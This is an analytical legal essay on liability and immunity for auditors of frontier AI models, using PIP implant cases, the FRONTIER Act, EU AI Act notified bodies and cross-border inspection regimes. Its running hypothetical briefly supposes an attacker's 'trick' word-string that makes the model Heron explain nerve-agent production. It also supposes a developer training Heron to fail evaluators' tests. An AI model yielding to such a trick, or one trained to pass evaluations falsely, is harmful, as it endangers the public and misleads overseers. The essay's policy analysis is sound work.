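TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*). It never examined an implant. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The first German court found that she had not proved that she was injured or that her implants contained industrial silicone. The second held that TÜV owed patients no duty, because its job was to help PIP reach the market.

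In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the EU rules at the request of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if evidence suggested that a product might break the rules. The court also found that the notified body's involvement was meant to protect patients, but left the question of whether they could claim damages to national law.

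Schmitt then lost her case in Germany. In a later case brought by a health insurer, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get its products onto the market. But the court overturned the lower court's ruling that patients could never sue TÜV for negligence, and sent the case back.

This opening seems to have helped nobody. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. The statement mentions the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 decision but omits its 2020 decision, which was less favourable to the company.

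French courts changed course several times. The table combines accounts from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), DW's *PIP breast implants* and Le Quotidien du Médecin.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable to a first group of claimants |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | TÜV is not liable to them |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, the highest civil court | The Paris appeal court must hear the first case again |
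| February 2021 | Aix appeal court, in a second case | TÜV must pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women; about 6,200 others lose for lack of evidence |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable in the first case, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV broke its duty; the Lyon appeal court must decide the remaining questions |

Under the 2015 decision, women technically had to repay the advances they had received, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported at the time.

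A mismatch between PIP's purchases and its production persuaded the French judges. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some told investigators that looking at supplies was one of the first steps in an audit. The Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that the mismatch was an obvious warning sign that should have prompted a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone only when they knew auditors were coming.

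TÜV replied that matching purchases to production was complicated and that it had had no reason to try. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland also points out that the criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. That is true, but a certifier can be both deceived and careless. The sources also disagree about how well PIP hid the fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP forged invoices to make its purchases of approved gel look normal, whereas the French courts found that PIP had not falsified its figures for those purchases.

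Payments have been slow. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)). In January 2024, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024), a court ordered TÜV to pay over €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British. The Cour de cassation confirmed twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025)). The Lyon court's decisions can be appealed to the Cour de cassation again.

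Tarn's deceit would therefore not automatically excuse Lind. If Tarn's computing bills covered only 36 chemistry tests and Lind had looked at the bills, a French judge might well ask why she didn't open the logs.

### Proving that a better audit would have prevented the harm

The bank could prove causation fairly easily, because it only has to show that it would not have lent the money if Lind had reported the skipped tests. The train passengers' case depends on what Tarn would have done. They must show that a careful audit would have found the gap, that someone would then have acted, and that this would have stopped the attack. If the chances of these are 90%, 60% and 80%, each is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 43%, and civil courts generally require more than 50%.

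The middle step is weaker because Tarn has the final say on release. Its managers already knew that they had skipped the tests, so they might have ignored Lind's report as well. If she had to send her report to an official who could restrict Heron, the chance that someone would act might rise to 80%, and the chance of the whole chain to 58%. A duty to report to the government therefore makes it easier for victims to sue, even if the law that creates the duty has no provision on damages.

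English courts sometimes award part of a financial loss, in proportion to the chance that someone else would have acted differently. But in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to award proportional damages to a patient whose doctor's mistake had reduced his chance of recovery. A court would probably refuse them to the passengers too.

Rare harms also leave little statistical evidence. Suppose Heron would have had a 1% chance of contributing to such an attack even after a careful audit, and a 1.5% chance after Lind's careless one. If an attack happens, there is only a one in three chance that the carelessness made the difference. The passengers would need to show that this attacker used this trick, and the best evidence is in Tarn's records of the attacker's conversations with Heron.

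The PIP cases depended on similar details. The Cour de cassation partly overturned the Aix ruling because that ruling had blamed TÜV for certified implants going back to April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the audit that should have caught the mismatch took place in November 2004.

A law could help by requiring Tarn to keep its records, and by making the auditor prove that no one would have acted on a serious problem she carelessly missed, even if she had reported it. Her firm might then sometimes pay for harm that Tarn would have caused anyway, so this rule would work best with a cap on the firm's liability.

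### The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verifiers

Suppose that the attack injures 300 people, and that Lind's firm held a federal licence under the FRONTIER Act when it assessed Heron. Most of these questions would no longer matter, because the U.S. House text makes a licensed verifier immune, under federal and state law, from "all claims for loss" connected with a catastrophic risk that materialises. This would bar claims by the victims, the bank, the fund and the hospital, and apparently by Tarn too.

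The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the verifier acted

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk, so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

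Lind's failure to open the logs would fall far short of the definition. If she had hidden the trick to keep Tarn as a client, she might meet it, though her lawyers would argue that she wanted to keep the client, not to hurt anyone. Even if she met the definition, people who lost only money or property could not sue.

The victims would also need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They could not demand documents until Lind's firm had had its chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case and the judge had ruled on any such request. But Tarn, her firm and the government hold the documents that would show what Lind knew, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests. Without a whistleblower, the victims might never learn enough to keep the case from being dismissed. The firm would also have a complete defence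 if it had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance.

The immunity probably wouldn't cover the original attack on 30 people, because the bill's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Lind's firm could therefore owe more for 30 victims than for 300. The yearly compliance auditors get no immunity. A laboratory that ran chemistry tests for a licensed firm would take on the firm's duties, but the bill doesn't specify whether it would also get the firm's immunity.

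The immunity has been in the plan since at least the June 2026 draft, which IAPP's *A view from DC* described. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists verifiers' duties but omits the immunity.

### Whether auditors need immunity

The best argument for immunity is that nobody could insure the losses. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and a court would make Lind's firm pay the full loss in 5% of such accidents. The firm would owe an average of $1 million a year, which is its whole profit from auditing Tarn. Tarn could easily pay a higher fee to make up for that. But Trout expects the supply of cover for developers to run out somewhere above $500 million, so it would be hard to find an insurer that could pay $2 billion at once.

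Unlimited liability without insurance could leave the public with the auditors least able to pay damages. A large accountancy firm with billions to lose could refuse to audit Heron, while a firm worth $30 million could accept because it can't lose more than that.

The PIP cases are a reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. In 2018 a lawyer for the victims estimated that TÜV could owe €6 billion, or €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. If all of the roughly 13,000 women who won at Aix in 2021 received the average award of 2023, the total would be about €215 million. TÜV Rheinland was still in business ten years after it first lost in court. But it is a large company with many other customers, which may not be true of AI auditors.

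Immunity also removes a reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this general objection to the shield for developers in the early version of SB 813, and added that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. Under the FRONTIER Act, injured people could still sue Tarn, so they would lose most when Tarn could not pay. PIP's victims were in that position. Its insurer had limited its cover to €3 million and, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, to women who received their implants in France or Monaco. The 2005 law on vaccines at least came with a fund to compensate seriously injured people. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such fund.

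Revoking a licence would replace part of what lawsuits do. The Under Secretary could act before anyone was hurt and would not have to prove that the bad audit caused an accident. But victims would get no money from a revocation, and it depends on an official choosing to investigate. A firm that lost its licence would also still be immune for its old reports, because the immunity depends on holding a licence at the time of the assessment.

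### Caps, compulsory insurance and shared blame

Legislators could limit what auditors owe without abolishing their liability. German law generally caps a careless auditor's liability for one audit of a listed company at €16 million, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence. Under American securities law, a defendant who did not knowingly break the law usually pays only a share of the loss proportional to its blame. Under a 2002 American law on anti-terrorism products, the government decides how much insurance the seller of an approved product must carry, and the seller's liability for an attack is capped at that amount.

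To compare these rules, suppose Heron causes $2 billion of harm and Tarn can pay only half. A court puts 10% of the blame on Lind's firm, which is worth $30 million and has no insurance unless the law requires it.

| Rule | The firm owes | The firm or its insurer pays | Victims receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability for whatever Tarn can't pay | $1 billion | $30 million | $1.03 billion |
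| Liability in proportion to blame | $200 million | $30 million | $1.03 billion |
| Cap of $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | $1.03 billion |
| Cap of $100 million, with compulsory insurance for that sum | $100 million | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |

Victims recover the most under the cap backed by insurance, even though the firm owes ten times as much under full liability. They would still be $900 million short, so this rule would not replace the industry pool and government layer that others have proposed for developers.

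The cover would cost $8 million a year at 8% of the limit, the rate used earlier for Tarn's own insurance. That is more than twice Lind's fee, but small for a company that spends $20 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Lind's firm should also pay the first few million dollars of any claim, because otherwise only the insurer would lose money when Lind was careless. The insurer would also have a reason to check her work, and could charge more if her team did badly in tests with planted faults.

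A liability cap should not protect an auditor who lies. But insurers normally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so removing the cap for dishonest auditors could leave their victims able to collect only from a firm worth $30 million. The law could instead make the insurer pay the victims up to the policy's limit and then recover the money from the firm, as compulsory car insurance does in some countries.

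## How duties could hold across borders

Compulsory insurance in Illinois would do little for a patient in Lyon if the policy covered only claims in American courts. Tarn sells Heron in dozens of countries, while most of the laws that bind its auditor stop at a border. Suppose Lind's firm is in Chicago and Tarn sends her report to regulators abroad. Three things can go wrong:

- *Acceptance.* Another country may not count the report towards its own requirements, so Tarn has to pay for a second audit.
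- *Reach.* Another country may accept the report but have no way to see Lind's working papers or punish her firm if the report is false.
- *Contradiction.* One country may require Lind to hand over something that another forbids her to disclose.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If France accepted Lind's report without having any power over her, it would rely on Illinois to discipline her, but the Illinois audit law has no penalty for auditors.

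### The EU's notified bodies

The EU solved the problem of acceptance among its own members long ago. One member state designates a notified body, and that body's certificates then count in all 27. The AI Act extends this system to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must

- be established under the law of a member state;
- be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the company's competitors;
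- stay out of designing and marketing high-risk AI, and sell no consultancy that might conflict with its judgement;
- carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability;
- have enough expert staff of its own to judge any work it gives to subcontractors.

The rule on competitors closes a gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The rule on insurance is weaker than it looks because the article sets no amount.

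The designating authority must investigate a notified body that seems to be failing and, if it confirms the failure, restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, it must also make the body cancel any certificates it should not have issued. After a withdrawal, the other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems are safe and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects hospitals from suddenly losing a working product because its certifier failed in its duties.

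A government might supervise a local certifier leniently if the certifier earns its fees abroad. Article 37 of the *EU AI Act* therefore lets the Commission itself investigate a certifier, which the Act calls a notified body, and withdraw its designation if the member state will not act. Notified bodies must also tell one another which quality-system approvals they have refused, according to Springlex's copy of Article 45, so a company could not take a rejected quality system to a second certifier without that certifier being told of the refusal.

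### What notified bodies will and will not assess

Heron itself would not go to a notified body, because the act's conformity assessments cover AI systems for particular high-risk uses and the act regulates general-purpose models separately. Most high-risk systems will not undergo outside assessment either. The table combines the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the dates in the Digital Omnibus, the amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

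| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The company itself, if it fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The company itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

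The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

The amendment also lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI inside those products, provided that someone has already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for those products begin. The binding article gives only the application deadline, so a body still waiting for a decision in the spring of 2028 could not be sure whether it was still allowed to assess the AI.

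Another change moves the EU towards assigned auditors. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office must now arrange that assessment. The Commission gives the job to a notified body, which the company pays directly, and can take the job away at once if the work is poor. If Tarn turned Heron into a product that reads people's emotions from their faces, it might have to pay an assessor it did not choose. The rule will cover few products because it excludes AI in medical devices and several other groups.

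The EU may not yet have a notified body for AI. DEKRA (2026), a German certifier, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for biometric AI, and described itself as authorised to assess such systems. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British Standards Institution, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. But according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, only a body that a state has designated and reported to the Commission may do this work under the act, and no designation has been confirmed.

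Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that an association of medical-device certifiers warned the Commission that a shortage of assessors could hinder the act. Its members would earn fees from faster designation, but they also know how long designation took under the medical-device rules.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to Tarn even if Tarn has no office in Europe, because the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can show they do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

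The code asks its signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, on top of the company's own tests. Evaluators qualify if they

1. know the risk well and have skill and experience in testing models;
2. have suitable information security;
3. agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. This restriction would stop Tarn from studying Lind's chemistry questions and training Heron to fail them.

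The code excuses a developer from using an outside evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office. Tarn could make a failed search more likely by offering a low fee or an impossible schedule, so the value of this exception depends on how closely officials read the justification.

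The three criteria cover skill and secrecy. Unlike Article 31, they do not ban consultancy or require insurance, so the EU sets stricter written conditions for the certifier of a face-recognition camera than for the evaluator of a model that might help someone make a nerve agent.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint outside experts to test a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Commission's powers apply to Tarn and give it access to much of the evidence that Lind used. But the fines are for developers, and the code creates no penalty for an evaluator who does careless work.

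### Recognising auditors from other countries

Lind's Chicago firm could not become a notified body. Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body from outside the EU can do this work only if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets equivalent requirements. No such agreement appears to cover AI. The firm could open a subsidiary in the EU instead. British certifiers lost their EU status when the United Kingdom left the single market, and BSI now certifies medical devices for the EU through a company in the Netherlands. A subsidiary also makes duties easier to enforce, because European officials can inspect its office and a court can seize its assets.

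The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports mutual recognition of assessments in line with the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Under that agreement, members must accept foreign results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own.

Trade agreements on assessment usually let the exporting country's laboratories test products against the *importing* country's rules, so neither side has to accept the other's standards. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998. It works for radio equipment, among other things, but its parts on electrical safety and medical devices never came fully into operation. A similar agreement for AI would let Lind assess a system in Chicago against EU law, but it would not make an audit against Illinois law valid in the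 EU.

Accreditation bodies can recognise one another's work across borders through private agreements. Their international networks send teams from several countries to examine each member, and members that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Toronto could then accept certificates from a certifier accredited in Tokyo under ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers. No regulator has to accept them unless its own law requires it, and the network cannot fine a certifier. Developers may also seek out the most lenient country. If 30 countries recognise one another and only one is lax, a developer could get an easy certificate there and present it to buyers in the other 29.

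Even a strict system of recognition depends on the home country's supervision. A German body certified the French manufacturer PIP, and women in many countries received its breast implants.

### Ships and the *Erika* judgment

Shipping has relied on private inspectors across borders for longer than any other trade. The country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its safety, and usually lets a classification society survey the ship and issue its certificates. Other countries accept those certificates, but can still inspect the ship in port and detain it if it is dangerous. The EU also recognises societies directly. Its officials inspect them, and the Commission can fine them up to 5% of the relevant turnover, even if their head offices are in Asia or America.

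In December 1999, the tanker *Erika*, which flew the Maltese flag, broke apart off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. RINA, an Italian society, had renewed the ship's certificates weeks before. A French criminal court convicted RINA in 2008, along with the oil company Total and two men who had owned and managed the ship. RINA argued that it had acted for Malta and so shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction. It held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. It also held that RINA had been reckless and so could not rely on a treaty that normally directs claims for oil spills to the shipowner.

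The immunity question arose again after a Panamanian-flagged ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifying ships for a fee is normally a commercial activity, even when a society does it for a government. Immunity therefore does not keep such a claim out of court unless the society was using public powers.

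These cases matter for the FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verifiers, which covers claims under American federal and state law. If Heron helped someone poison people on a train in Lyon, the victims could sue Lind's firm in France under French law, and a French court would have no obvious reason to apply an American immunity. Collecting damages would be harder, since an Illinois court might refuse to enforce the judgment against a firm that Congress had protected. The victims would have a much better chance of collecting if the firm had assets or insurance in Europe.

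### American inspectors and foreign audit firms

The United States extended its rules abroad more directly. Sarbanes-Oxley's registration and inspection rules also cover foreign firms that audit companies listed in America. Many countries let the PCAOB's inspectors in, often through joint inspections. China refused for more than a decade, partly because its laws on state secrets and securities restricted what auditors could show to foreigners. A Chinese auditor could therefore face contradictory duties, since it could break American law by withholding its papers or Chinese law by producing them.

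Congress broke the deadlock by threatening the auditors' clients. A December 2020 law banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, and Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies faced the ban. In August 2022 the two governments agreed that American inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine, read complete working papers and interview staff. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the PCAOB reported that it had full access for the first time.

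The first results covered KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. The sample was small and inspectors had deliberately picked risky audits, so the results do not show how bad the average audit was.

Lamoreaux's comparison of foreign auditors is better evidence. Compared with auditors in countries that shut out American inspectors, auditors in countries that admitted them were more likely to report serious weaknesses and to warn that a client might fail. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before the inspections began, which makes it more likely that the prospect of inspection caused the difference.

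A government can copy this approach only if it controls something companies badly want, as Chinese companies wanted access to American investors. The EU could plausibly bar Tarn from selling Heron to its 450 million people unless Lind's papers are open to European inspectors. A small country that tried the same might lose access to Heron.

### Federal and state audit laws

American states face the same problem of acceptance, but Congress can impose an answer. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would ban new state obligations for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. This is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. The summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the ban. States could still enforce laws of general application, protect children and regulate how companies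 use AI.

Illinois has already offered a different solution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that a developer may comply through a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Illinois can therefore accept audits done under federal rules while keeping its own law as a fallback. Under pre-emption, it would have no fallback if federal officials neglected their work, although its attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal rules.

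Some companies could also meet the Illinois threshold for an audit but not the federal one. Suppose a developer trains a large enough model, has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit because the developer's revenue is above $500 million, but the federal bill would not because its AI spending is below $1 billion. If the bill displaced the Illinois requirement, the developer would not have to get an audit.

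The summary describes a ban on duties for developers. California's registration law for auditors might survive it, since that law's duties fall on auditors, but a court would probably have to decide.

States can also avoid conflict by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the three states' laws share a template that has become a national standard in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's law, predicts that many governments elsewhere will want proof of safety testing before allowing a model to be deployed. If those governments wrote similar rules, one set of tests could satisfy several of them without a treaty.

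### One audit of Heron in three places

Suppose it is the autumn of 2028 and the FRONTIER Act has not passed. Lind's firm is auditing Tarn under the Illinois law. Tarn has signed the EU's code and voluntarily lets the UK's AI Security Institute test its models. A French manufacturer has built Heron into a diagnostic device, which the hospital group wants to use in France and England.

| Lind's work | Illinois | EU | UK |
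|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that Tarn followed its safety framework | Meets the yearly audit duty | Useful to the AI Office, but does not replace the code's model tests | No comparable duty |
| Testing Heron's help with chemical weapons | Supports the audit | Can meet the code for this risk, if her firm meets the three criteria | Useful to the institute, which would probably run its own tests |
| Declaring her firm's independence | No financial interest in Tarn, and no fee that depends on the result | Enough for the code, perhaps; a notified body must meet Article 31 | No fixed test |
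| Assessing the French device | Not part of the audit | Only a notified body can issue a certificate | Britain currently accepts many EU-certified devices |

Britain's acceptance of EU-certified devices shows that a country can recognise foreign assessments without an agreement or reciprocal recognition. For other public uses of AI, a British government toolkit calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the toolkit does not specify how independent these people must be. Lind would easily meet the requirement, but so might a colleague from outside the project team.

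One file of evidence could therefore support most of this work, with a separate conclusion for each place. If each of the three places required its own full audit, at the eight person-years estimated earlier, the total would be 24 person-years. If three-quarters of the work were common to all three, Lind could do those six person-years once and spend two more on each place, for a total of 12. There are perhaps 100 specialists outside government, so saving their time matters more than saving money.

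Sharing the file is harder. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. If the rules covered Heron's weights or its answers about nerve agents, Lind's French chemist might need a licence to work on the audit, and Lind might need one to send the answers to Brussels. The threat is realistic, since the US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

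Tarn's logs also contain conversations with Europeans. EU privacy law restricts sending those conversations abroad, and a demand from an American official is not by itself a sufficient reason to send them.

The sharpest contradiction would arise if Lind's firm had a Dutch subsidiary that served as the notified body for the French device. Suppose its staff discovered the string of words that makes Heron explain how to produce a nerve agent. Article 31 binds them to professional secrecy except toward the Dutch authorities that supervise notified bodies, with some allowance for disclosures required by law. It does not clearly let them warn Illinois, or even their colleagues in Chicago. An exception in Tarn's contract would not solve this, because a contract cannot override a statutory duty of secrecy. The EU would need to amend the law to add an exception for grave danger.

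The Hong Kong inspections suggest a compromise for ordinary working papers. European inspectors could read Lind's papers in Chicago without taking copies, and report only whether her evidence supported her conclusion. The American government would still have to license the visit if the papers contained controlled technology.

### The Paris Call and a proposed international body

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

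The alerts could help duties reach across borders a little. If an accident in Canada showed that Lind's report was wrong, France would hear of it and could review her other work. But the promise of testing gives France no reason to accept a Canadian audit, because the two countries have not agreed what an audit must show.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed a separate plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If this body could eventually repeat a sample of audits for all its members, countries without their own testing laboratories would no longer have to take Lind's word. But it would need access to developers' files, and most of the leading developers are in the United States, whose government opposes international regulation of AI.
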